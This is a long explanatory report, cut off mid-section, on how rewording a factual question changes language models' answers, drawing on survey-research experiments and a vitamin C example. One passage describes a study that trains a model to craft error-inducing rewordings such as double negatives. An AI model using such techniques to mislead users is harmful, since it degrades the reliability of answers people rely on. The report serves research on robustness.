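# How question wording changes the factual answers of language models, and who should bear the burden

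## The problem and the background needed to follow it

Language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these chatbots factual questions and phrase the same question in many different ways. Wording sensitivity is how much the factual content of a model's answer changes when someone rewords a question without changing what it asks. When it is high, two people who want to know the same fact can get different answers, one right and one wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure of reliability that a model's average score can hide.

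Take the question whether regular vitamin C prevents colds. Five people might type it in these ways:

- "Does taking vitamin C regularly prevent colds?" (the neutral form)
- "Does regular use of vitamin C keep people from catching colds?" (a neutral rewording)
- "Taking vitamin C regularly prevents colds, right?" (a form that seeks a yes)
- "Does taking vitamin C regularly prevent colds? I'm sure it does." (an assertion)
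- "How much vitamin C do I need to take regularly to prevent colds?" (a presupposition)

A neutral rewording changes the words or sentence structure but keeps the meaning and doesn't hint at an answer. A leaning wording suggests, assumes or asserts one answer, as "right?", "I'm sure it does" and "how much" do here. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted, as the "how much" question does when it assumes that some amount of vitamin C prevents colds. That question is a hard case because it literally asks for a dose, so it may not be the same question as the others. Deciding whether two wordings ask the same question requires separate tests.

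### The correct answer

A standard review of this question is *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, written by Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker in 2013 for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical trials. It pooled placebo-controlled trials of at least 0.2 grams of vitamin C a day. In the trials with ordinary members of the public, which included 10,708 people, the risk ratio for catching a cold was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.00). A ratio of 1 would mean that people on vitamin C and people on placebo were equally likely to catch a cold. The best estimate is a 3% lower risk with vitamin C, but the interval includes no difference. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not justify routine supplements.

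So the answer is no for most people. A fuller answer would include the finding that regular vitamin C shortened colds slightly, by 8% in adults and 14% in children. It might also include the exception, five trials with 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, in which vitamin C roughly halved the risk of catching a cold.

The reviewers would object to a flat "no" for everybody. Hemilä and Chalker (2026), in *Are the UK's vitamin C recommendations evidence-based?*, argue that the British recommendation of 40 milligrams a day doesn't account for groups who benefit from more. They cite four trials with British males in which vitamin C cut the number of colds by 30% on average. They acknowledge concentrating on trials with positive outcomes, and they still distinguish the general population from people under heavy physical stress. Their commentary is a reason to accept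 answers that mention exceptions, but it doesn't change the answer for an ordinary person to yes.

In the running example, a reply is correct if it tells an ordinary person that taking vitamin C regularly does not prevent colds, whether or not it mentions the exceptions, and incorrect if it says that it does. This standard applies to all five wordings, regardless of the reply's tone or length. A correct reply to the "how much" wording has to reject the assumption that vitamin C prevents colds, so "200 milligrams a day" would be wrong. "It may help a little" is hard to grade because it is true of how long colds last but misleading about catching them.

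### How a model turns a question into an answer

Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For the Claude models a token is about 3.5 English characters on average, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so the neutral form is roughly a dozen tokens. From this sequence the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats until the reply is finished. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls models "auto-regressive" when each prediction builds on the ones before. Early tokens therefore strongly influence the rest of the reply, so one that begins with "Yes" will probably go on to explain why vitamin C works.

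The five wordings are different sequences of tokens, and the model can compute different probabilities for each because no step in this procedure reduces the question to its meaning and discards the words. Training can bring the probabilities for equivalent wordings very close together, but the mechanism does not guarantee it.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the common name for these steps, a "chain of thought". The mechanism is the same, but the model generates far more tokens between the question and the answer. With more tokens, the model can recover from a bad start, but there are also more points where two replies can diverge.

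### Sampling, deterministic decoding and chance

Decoding is the step that turns the probabilities into an actual token. One method is sampling, which *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice: a token with a probability of 30% comes up about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how much room chance gets. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*, and *T* is the temperature, the probability of the token is

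$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose, for example, that the reply to the neutral form can begin with only two tokens, and that at a temperature of 1 "No" has a probability of 70% and "Yes" 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become about 84% and 16%, and at 2 they become about 60% and 40%. The formula is undefined at zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the most likely token every time, which is called deterministic or greedy decoding.

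Because a model's replies are sampled, they can differ even when the wording does not. This imaginary model, asked the neutral form twice at a temperature of 1, will give two different answers with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A researcher who asked the neutral form once and the neutral rewording once, and got "No" and then "Yes", would therefore have learned almost nothing about wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gives the same warning about creative writing, where noise can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt if each prompt is sampled only once.

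Researchers can avoid the trap by using deterministic decoding, as Faghih and colleagues do, or by sampling each wording many times and comparing how often each answer comes up. The choice affects how large the effect of wording appears. Suppose rewording a neutral question lowers the probability of "No" from 70% to 45%. Under deterministic decoding, the neutral form gets "No" every time and the rewording gets "Yes" every time, so wording accounts for all the variance in correctness. Under sampling, both wordings get both answers, and if a researcher asks them equally often, wording accounts for only about 6% of the variance and chance for the rest. Deterministic decoding can also miss a large effect. A fall from 95% to 55% is bigger, but "No" is still the more likely answer, so the output doesn't change.

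The two methods are probably best read as answers to different questions. Deterministic decoding tests whether wording alone can change the answer, while repeated sampling comes closer to what people see in a product that samples. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how robust models are to changed prompts, divides the variation in correctness into the difficulty of the question, the effect of the prompt, and variability from run to run. Its simpler version has only two parts, which makes its figure for the prompt an upper bound.

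Deterministic decoding can also give different replies to the same question. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two are added first. That order can vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests in a batch. The rounding error is usually too small to matter, but it can change which token the model picks when the top two have similar probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the most likely next token in one run was "know", at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the two replies differed from that token onward.

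Anthropic also warns users that identical inputs can produce different outputs, even at a temperature of zero. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes changed text from a changed result. One reply may use "know" where another uses "have", yet both can give the same facts about vitamin C. A careful test of question wording therefore compares the facts in the replies. It also repeats each question with identical wording to measure how often the answer changes anyway.

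The rest of the setup has to stay fixed too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the wordings in a comparison to have the same task, content, answer format and scoring method. This rule draws partly on survey research, where people's answers also depend on wording. If one version of the vitamin C question allowed only a yes or no and another allowed a paragraph, a difference between the replies could come from the format.

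### Training and the material around the question

A model's probabilities come from its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet good at answering questions. Its training text plausibly includes confident claims both that vitamin C prevents colds and that it does not. Cochrane recounts that the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling concluded in the 1970s that vitamin C prevents colds, that more than two dozen new trials followed, and that the vitamin has been widely sold and used for this purpose.

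Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human feedback, where people rank alternative answers, or from an automatic check, which suits tasks such as mathematics. Human feedback and automatic checks can reward different things. For example, a person ranking two replies about vitamin C may prefer the one that sounds better without knowing what the trials found.

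Other methods change the model's input and leave its weights alone. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company might use it to tell the model to correct false assumptions before answering. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents, which could include Cochrane's findings, and gives them to the model along with the question. But the search typically starts from the user's words, so the wording can affect which documents the model receives as well as how it responds to the question. "How much vitamin C do I need" may bring up pages about doses, while the neutral form would bring up trials.

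A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. Standard benchmarks include only one wording of each question. A model that answers the neutral wording of the vitamin C question correctly earns full credit, but the score doesn't show whether it would answer the other four wordings correctly.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer trains the model, the deployer builds a product on it, and the user asks the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that designs a customer service chatbot and runs it on another company's model. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and offers them to the public through ChatGPT.

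The names vary between sources. OpenAI, for example, uses "developers" for the people who build applications on its models, whom this report calls deployers. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, "developers" direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

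A hypothetical online pharmacy licenses a model for its chatbot. A customer asks how much vitamin C to take to prevent colds, and the chatbot names a dose. The developer could have trained the model to question the assumption that vitamin C prevents colds. The pharmacy could have written a better system prompt, connected the chatbot to medical reviews, or used software to reword the question neutrally before the model received it. The customer could have asked neutrally, but someone who believes the assumption has no particular reason to notice the mistake in the question.

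There are two questions about cases like this. The first is how often a change of wording alone changes the factual answers of current models. The second is who should be responsible for removing the effect, given that the developer can change the model itself, the deployer can change what surrounds it, and the user can change little besides their question.

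## What survey research found about wording

Since the 1940s, survey researchers have studied how wording alone changes people's answers, to learn how much of a poll result came from the pollster's phrasing rather than the public's views. Most of their experiments concern opinions, but some of the best known concern facts, such as how fast a car was going or whether the Holocaust happened.

### The split-ballot experiment

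In a split-ballot experiment, randomly chosen halves of a sample get different wordings of one question. *Forbid Or Allow?*, a CBS News article by Kathy Frankovic, who directed surveys there, mentions three easy ways to assign the wordings: tossing a coin, alternating them from one interview to the next, and using the odd or even last digit of a phone number. Because only chance decides who hears which wording, the halves should be alike in everything else, including what they believe. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points only one time in twenty.

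Researchers give each wording to half the sample, rather than both to everyone, because people who have just answered one version remember it and will probably try to be consistent. This method shows only the net difference between the two groups. If a rewording moved 10% of people from yes to no and another 10% from no to yes, both halves would give the same results. The difference between the groups is therefore the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the wording.

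### Forbidding, allowing and agreeing

Donald Rugg published the most famous of these experiments in 1941. He asked half of his sample whether the United States should "allow public speeches against democracy" and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic recounts that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, although the two answers should mean the same thing. According to *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook panel, Rugg thought "forbid" made the implied threat to civil liberties "more apparent".

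Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran experiments with the two words in the 1970s and reported them in a 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Schuman later repeated Rugg's question with Jon Krosnick. In December 1983, about 37% of Americans would not allow the speeches and about 19% would forbid them (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988, *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*). Opposition had fallen by about half or more since 1941 with either word, but the gap between the words had hardly changed, from 21 points to 19. A pollster who used either word consistently would have got the trend right, but it is much harder to say how many Americans opposed the speeches.

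The gap also depends on the topic. Frankovic cites a 1989 American survey in which 32% would not allow marriage between black and white people and 19% would forbid it. For a speech by an "admitted communist", the figures were 35% and 34%. She calls double-digit gaps the exception. She also suggests that "allow" can imply approval. If so, "forbid" and "not allow" differ slightly in meaning, which would explain part of Rugg's gap.

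Agree/disagree questions have a different weakness, acquiescence, the tendency to agree or say yes whatever the content. In four tests that Krosnick and Schuman describe, half of the sample said whether they agreed that "individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness", and the other half chose between individuals and social conditions. The agree/disagree form raised the share who blamed individuals by 12 to 24 points. Krosnick and Schuman presume that acquiescence caused the increase. A sharper test would add a third group, asked whether they agree that social conditions are more to blame. If acquiescence is the cause, more of this group should blame social conditions than in the group given a choice.

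### Questions of fact

These experiments asked people for opinions about speeches and crime, which can't be marked right or wrong, so they don't show whether wording makes people's answers to factual questions less accurate.

A single adjective can carry a presupposition. Sassoon's linguistics paper *Be positive! Norm-Related Implications and Beyond* points out that "How short is John?" implies that John is short. "How tall is John?" has no such implication, since people ask it about short and tall men alike. In 1973, the psychologist Richard Harris had people guess the height of a basketball player, and those asked "how short" guessed lower than those asked "how tall". In this report's terms, "how tall" is the neutral form and "how short" is a leaning wording.

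The choice of verb can also bias a question. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked them to estimate the cars' speed. Nine students answered "About how fast were the cars going when they smashed into each other?" The other four groups of nine each got a different verb.

| Verb in the question | Average estimate (miles per hour) |
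|---|---|
| contacted | 31.8 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| smashed | 40.8 |

Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' estimates averaged 37.7 miles per hour for the crash at 20, 36.2 for the one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40. Doubling the real speed made almost no difference, while changing the verb moved the average by 9 miles per hour. The students were poor judges of speed, which is probably why one word had so much influence. A verb that raises estimates makes them less accurate for a crash at 20 miles per hour but may make them more accurate for one at 40.

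Loftus and Palmer thought "smashed" might have changed how the students remembered the crash, or might only have tipped them toward the higher figure when they were unsure. To find out which, they showed another film to 150 students. Fifty then answered the speed question with "smashed", fifty answered it with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, all of them said whether they had seen broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group that got no speed question.

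If "smashed" had only nudged students toward a higher speed estimate, it shouldn't have made them more likely to report broken glass, so the glass reports favour a changed memory. But the students might instead have reasoned that a fast crash breaks glass. Loftus and Palmer checked this by comparing students who had given similar speeds, and those who had heard "smashed" were still about 12 percentage points more likely to report glass. This is suggestive, but the groups were small and the speed bands were five miles per hour wide, so differences in estimated speed could still explain some of the gap.

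The list of possible answers can have a similar influence. In *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked people how long they watched television each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". Both let people report whether they watched more than two and a half hours. Of those given the higher scale, 37.5% said they did, compared with 16.2% of those given the lower scale.

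Schwarz and Bienias (1987), in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, compared two explanations for why the response scale changes people's answers. People may not know how much television they watch, so they take the middle of the scale as typical and estimate from there. Or they may know but not want to tick a box that looks extreme. The first explanation predicts that the scale will affect reports about a stranger more than reports about oneself, because people know less about a stranger. The second predicts the reverse.

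In an experiment with 142 students, the high scale raised the share who reported more than ten hours of television a week by 32 points when students described themselves, 37 points for a close friend and 58 points for a typical student. In a second experiment, on how many glasses of beer male students drank in a bar, the effect was 15 points for themselves and 45 points for a friend. Both patterns fit the idea that respondents were estimating. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the differences between the three effects in the television experiment were not statistically significant.

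Strictly speaking, the television result comes from the answer format, since the question itself stayed the same.

### The Roper poll

The most public failure of question wording concerned a fact that nearly everyone knew. In November 1992 the Roper Organization surveyed 992 adults and 506 high school students for the American Jewish Committee. One question was whether it seemed possible or impossible to them "that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". Among the adults, 22% chose "possible" and 12% said they did not know. The results came out in April 1993, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that they had shocked Holocaust survivors such as the Nobel laureate Elie Wiesel.

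Roper's question contained a double negative. To say that the Holocaust happened, a person had to call it *impossible* that it *never* happened. The Gallup Organization, which had no part in the original poll, ran a split-ballot experiment in January 1994. JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994) reports that 33% chose "possible" with Roper's wording, while 9% said they doubted that the Holocaust happened when asked plainly. On a more specific follow-up, fewer than 3% said that it definitely or probably did not happen.

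Roper repeated its survey in March 1994. People could now say either that it seemed possible that the extermination never happened or that they felt "certain that it happened". According to JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994), 1.1% chose "possible", 8% were unsure and 91% were certain. The repeat alone wouldn't prove that the wording caused the difference between the two surveys, because more than a year had passed, and *Schindler's List* and new Holocaust museums in Washington and Los Angeles had drawn attention to the subject. Gallup's experiment is better evidence because the two halves of its sample differed only in the wording they heard.

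Burns Roper, the firm's retired chairman, explained that his colleagues had concentrated on not leading people toward a yes and had missed the double negative. The checks before publication didn't catch the mistake because the result looked consistent with the survey's other 16 questions. When pollsters used the question in Britain, France and Germany, 5 to 8% gave the doubting answer, which seemed to vindicate the question. The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* attributes much of the 14-month delay before a full public correction to the client, which resisted a vigorous repudiation of the first poll.

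Alarming poll results can also have causes other than wording. In January 2024 the Pew Research Center re-examined an online poll that had found Holocaust denial among young Americans. It asked 5,140 adults, recruited by more rigorous methods, the same questions in the same words. This reverses a split-ballot experiment by keeping the wording fixed, so any difference in the results must come from something else. Pew warned that the original poll may have misled the public.

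### Why wording changes answers

By the 1980s researchers had documented many wording effects but had little idea why they happened. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) complained that nobody had proposed a general theory, so researchers couldn't predict when an effect would occur. There are now several competing explanations, although they overlap and aren't all meant to explain the same thing.

In 1988, Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering a question into four steps, an account they later developed in a book with Lance Rips. People work out what the question means (comprehension), search their memory (retrieval), combine what they remember into an answer (judgment) and fit that answer to the available options (response). Wording can interfere at any step. Roper's double negative interfered with comprehension, since most of the people it confused presumably knew the fact. In the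 television experiments, people seem to have gone wrong at judgment, when they estimated. If embarrassment had been the cause, they would have gone wrong at response.

On this account, a remedy for one step won't help with another. Removing a double negative helps people who misread the question, but no rephrasing will give people a record of their television watching. *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) describes problems of both kinds. When a British survey asked whether people had "looked at" a newspaper, some took this to mean seeing it on a bookstall and others reading it fairly fully. In another example, where the difficulty is retrieval, people asked how often they had eaten dinner in a restaurant over three months reported 20.5 visits on average. When the survey listed Chinese, Greek, Italian and other types separately, the average was 26.0. The list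 probably reminded people of visits they had forgotten, but researchers often assume that the higher figure is better without checking it against any record.

Krosnick's theory of satisficing holds that searching memory thoroughly is hard work, so a person with little interest in the survey will settle for an answer that seems good enough. Surveys encourage this because, according to Schwarz, they usually allow less than a minute per question. The theory predicts larger wording effects when the question is difficult, the person is tired or bored, or careful thinking comes less easily to them. The television results fit the prediction about difficulty. The evidence on ability is mixed. Schuman and Presser expected better-educated people to be less affected by wording but found no consistent difference.

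Philip Converse offered a more pessimistic explanation in 1964, arguing that many people have no real opinion on political issues and politely pick an answer almost at random. This would explain why answers are unstable even when the wording stays the same. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite two political questions that the same people answered twice, six months apart. Only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. On Converse's view, wording should affect people with these "non-attitudes" but have little effect on people with real opinions.

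Zaller and Feldman think that most people have too many opinions rather than none. A person has a mix of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other. The question brings a few of them to mind, especially any the person has thought about recently, and the answer is their average. One teacher in their study wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

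The arithmetic resembles that of a model's sampled replies. Suppose that 80% of a person's considerations favour more spending, and that one comes to mind at random in each interview and decides the answer. The person will give the same answer in two interviews 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If three independent considerations come to mind and the majority decides, the person will favour more spending about 90% of the time and give the same answer twice about 81% of the time. The theory therefore predicts that people who think of more considerations will give more stable answers. It also predicts that a question will shift answers if it brings one side's reasons to mind, and that evenly divided people will shift most.

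Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. Among people who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia, 73% said they would, presumably because the earlier question made them think about fairness. Rugg similarly suggested that the word "forbid" affects answers by making people think about civil liberties.

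Zaller and Feldman also tested the theory directly in 1987, by having people describe what had gone through their minds as they answered. When all of a person's remarks over two interviews favored the same side, the answer stayed the same from one month to the next in 87 to 96% of cases. When the remarks were evenly split, it stayed the same in 50 to 59%. But the evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 people each, and remarks that people make after answering may be justifications rather than causes. The relationship was weaker in another group, who talked about the issue before answering.

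Their theory concerns political opinions, but something similar could happen with a fact that a person only half knows. Someone unsure whether vitamin C prevents colds may remember a friend's recommendation one day and a news report about a trial another day. A question that starts "How much" seems more likely to bring the friend's recommendation to mind.

### Whether firm opinions resist wording

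Pollsters long assumed that wording affects only people who don't care much about the issue. Stanley Payne wrote in 1951 that people with strong feelings should give about the same reply even when the question is heavily loaded. Converse's explanation suggests this too.

Krosnick and Schuman tested the assumption that question wording has less effect on people with firm views, using 27 experiments in national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Each half of the sample heard a different version of a question, and then everyone said how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were. The gap between versions was smaller among people with firm views in 15 comparisons and larger in 16, and the average difference was close to zero. In December 1983, for example, the gap between "forbid" and "allow" was 17 points among people who were very certain and 19 points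 among people who found the issue difficult.

Adding a middle option to a question, such as keeping the penalties for marijuana about the same, did have more effect on people with weaker views, who chose it much more readily than people with stronger views. All three experiments with this change are among the 15 comparisons that favour the common belief. For the other kinds of change combined, 12 comparisons favour it and 16 do not.

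The result for the question closest to a factual one is less clear-cut. Krosnick and Schuman asked people to guess whether America's oil would run out in about 15 years or there would still be plenty in 25. Half the sample heard "used up" first and half heard it last, which is about as neutral as a change can be. The percentages are for people who said the oil would run out.

| How certain people were | "Used up" read first | "Used up" read last | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
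|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 7.8% | 16.7% | 8.9 points | 2.4 |
| Not very certain | 28.7% | 47.0% | 18.3 points | 2.2 |

The order shifted uncertain people's answers by twice as many percentage points as those of people who were certain. Krosnick and Schuman nevertheless count this as no difference, because their test uses a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. On that scale the effects are almost the same, since hearing "used up" last multiplied the odds of choosing it by a little over two in both groups. Their scale is a sensible way to test whether order affects both groups in the same way, but percentage points better show how many answers change, and by that measure certainty did reduce the effect. A repeat in 1983 gave a similar pattern, with a shift of 6.0 points among people who were certain and 12.8 among those who were not.

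The certainty ratings also call for caution, because people rated their certainty after answering, when the wording could already have affected the rating. Krosnick and Schuman checked for this and found few differences in the ratings between versions. Zaller and Feldman also cite a 1989 study of question order by Tourangeau and others, in which people who cared about an issue but had mixed feelings shifted by 19 points on average, while everyone else resisted. That would suggest that mixed feelings, rather than indifference, make people easier to sway. But people who called abortion or free speech a difficult issue presumably had mixed feelings too, and in most of Krosnick and Schuman's experiments they were not clearly easier to sway.

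The common belief that wording matters less to people who are sure of their views is probably wrong as a general rule about opinions. The evidence is too thin to say whether it holds for facts. But being sure of a fact doesn't protect people from misreading the question. In 1994, 91% of Americans said they were certain the Holocaust happened, yet a third of those who heard Roper's original wording that year gave the answer that implied doubt.

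### From people to language models

The split-ballot method also works on language models, where it is more powerful. When Krosnick and Schuman wanted to try both versions of the crime question on the same people, they waited six months between interviews. A model that starts a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones has no previous answer to stay consistent with. A researcher can therefore ask it each wording a thousand times and see which questions change from right to wrong and which from wrong to right. A researcher can't see this by splitting a human sample in half, because opposite changes cancel out.

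A thousand replies from one model to the same question give a precise estimate of how that model answers it, but very little information about other questions or other models. To generalise, a researcher testing a model needs many questions, just as a pollster needs many people.

Explanations that depend on human limits should not carry over to models. A model doesn't get bored or hurry to finish an interview, so satisficing in Krosnick's sense has no obvious counterpart. There is also no reason to assume that a model hides anything out of embarrassment. But models learn from human writing, and often from human ratings, so they may reproduce acquiescence or similar habits without the human causes. Whether they do needs to be tested directly, and a similar pattern of answers wouldn't show that the cause is the same. Likewise, the arithmetic of Zaller and Feldman's theory resembles token sampling,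 but that is not evidence that a model weighs considerations as people do.

Other explanations depend less on human psychology. "Smashed", "how short" and a scale that starts at two and a half hours all contain information, and a listener who knows little else may reasonably use it. A model receives the same words and could do the same. A double negative is also part of the text a model reads. Roper's pollsters took care not to lead people and still produced a misleading question, and anyone who writes test questions for a model could make the same mistake.

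Percentages from surveys of people can't be used to predict how large the effect will be in a model. Even among people, swapping "forbid" for "allow" changed the results by 21 percentage points for speeches against democracy in 1941 and by one point for a communist's speech in 1989.

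## When two wordings ask the same question

Kathy Frankovic's suggestion that "allow" can imply approval raises a problem for any experiment on wording, because two versions of a question that differ slightly in meaning may have different correct answers. Before counting a model's changed answer about vitamin C as a mistake, a researcher therefore has to show that both wordings mean the same thing. Researchers use at least three standards for this, which sometimes give conflicting results.

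### Three standards of sameness

The truth conditions of a statement are the circumstances in which it is true. "20% of patients die within five years" and "80% of patients survive for five years" have the same truth conditions, because neither can be true without the other. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, apply this standard when they reword benchmark questions.

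A question is neither true nor false, so the standard can't be applied to it directly. Dekker, Aloni and Groenendijk describe the usual solution, which is to analyse a question by its "answerhood conditions", or what counts as an answer to it. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* distinguishes two families of theories. Answer-set theories identify a question's meaning with the set of its basic answers, and partition theories treat a question as dividing the possible states of the world into classes, one for each complete answer. On either view, "Does taking vitamin C regularly prevent colds?" has two possible answers, that it does and that it doesn't, and any wording with the same two answers meets the standard.

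The second standard is mutual entailment, which means that each statement must be true whenever the other is. In pure logic, this is equivalent to having the same truth conditions. In practice it is stricter, because researchers run entailment tests on the whole text of a wording, including anything the asker asserts or assumes.

The third standard is based on what the person wants to know. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola count two questions as equivalent if they have the same "information-seeking intent" and their answers can be interchanged. Their example pairs "How many calories in a cucumber?" with the bare search phrase "calories cucumber". Most people would know how to answer the search phrase, even though it isn't a sentence and entails nothing.

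Here is how the standards treat other ways of asking about vitamin C, each compared with the neutral form.

| Wording | Same possible answers | Mutual entailment of the whole text | Same information sought, interchangeable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does regular use of vitamin C keep people from catching colds?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Taking vitamin C regularly prevents colds, right?" | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
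| "Does taking vitamin C regularly prevent colds? I'm sure it does." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "How much vitamin C do I need to take regularly to prevent colds?" | No | No | Disputable |
| "vitamin C colds" | Unclear | No | Unclear, since it may be about treatment |

For factual answers, the most useful definition is probably that two wordings ask the same question if a correct and complete answer to either would also be a correct and complete answer to the other, whatever the facts turn out to be. Under this definition, adding "I'm sure it does" to a question doesn't change what is being asked, although it makes the wording lean toward yes.

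The "how much" wording and the neutral form are different questions because they fail the last condition, "whatever the facts turn out to be". "Vitamin C doesn't prevent colds" is a good reply to both, but only because the "how much" wording presupposes something false. If vitamin C did prevent colds, the right reply to the neutral form would be "yes" and the right reply to the other would be a dose, and neither could replace the other. Although the questions differ, both depend on whether vitamin C prevents colds, so a model that answers no to the neutral form and then names a dose has contradicted itself.

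### Hard cases

Negating a question can reverse the yes-or-no answer without changing what is being asked. "Does vitamin C fail to prevent colds?" asks the same thing as the neutral form, but the correct reply now begins with "yes". A grader that checked only the first word would wrongly record a consistent model as having changed its answer. Negation can also cause confusion, as it did in Roper's question about the Holocaust. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to reword questions in ways that cause errors, and their instructions suggest double negatives as one technique. A model that gets double negatives wrong is sensitive to wording, but this is weak evidence about how it responds to the phrasing that ordinary users choose.

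"How tall is John?" and "How short is John?" have the same numerical answer. But linguists who study such opposites have documented "subtly different information" in the two adjectives, according to Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*. If John is a basketball player, a good reply to "How short is John?" might add that he is tall. Both replies should still give the same height in centimetres, whereas the guesses in Richard Harris's experiment changed with the wording.

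People also make vague terms precise when they rephrase. One of Campese and Lauriola's rewordings asks about an "average" cucumber, which the original doesn't mention. Nearly everyone would read the original that way, so the change is harmless. In the question about vitamin C and colds, replacing "regularly" with "every day" is a little riskier, because regular use need not be daily. The answer stays the same here because the trials in the Cochrane review tested daily doses. Replacing "prevent" with "help with" would change the answer to "yes, a little", since vitamin C does shorten colds slightly.

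The last case is a question that reveals the asker's expertise. "Does ascorbic acid prophylaxis prevent the common cold?" means the same as the neutral form but probably comes from someone with medical training, who may want the risk ratio and its confidence interval. The reply can reasonably be more technical, but it should still say no. A detail about the asker matters to the factual answer when it changes whom the question is about. If the person had written "I coach marathon runners", the question would arguably be about marathon runners, who are one of the exceptions in the Cochrane review.

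### Information in the choice of words

Psychologists have long argued over a similar problem in human decisions. People rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than ground beef labeled "25% fat". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions should lead to identical decisions, and many researchers therefore treated these framing effects as evidence of irrationality.

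Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, reply that logical equivalence is the wrong test. A shopper who reads the label learns the composition of the beef and also that somebody chose to describe it as lean, and people don't choose descriptions at random. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they therefore propose a stricter test, information equivalence. Two descriptions meet it only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the listener's decision from the speaker's preference for one over the other.

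The argument is a short piece of probability. Let *C* be some background fact, and suppose speakers are more likely to use description *A* when *C* is true than when it is false. If *B* is the only alternative description, then

$$P(A \mid C) > P(A \mid \text{not } C) \quad \Rightarrow \quad P(C \mid A) > P(C \mid B)$$

A listener who hears *A* should think *C* more likely than a listener who hears *B*, even if *A* and *B* are logically equivalent.

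Speakers seem to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of people whose die had one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. A listener who thinks both dice equally likely and hears "black three times out of six" should therefore put the chance that the die has one black side at about 70% (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36)). If the speaker had mentioned white instead, the figure would be about 21%.

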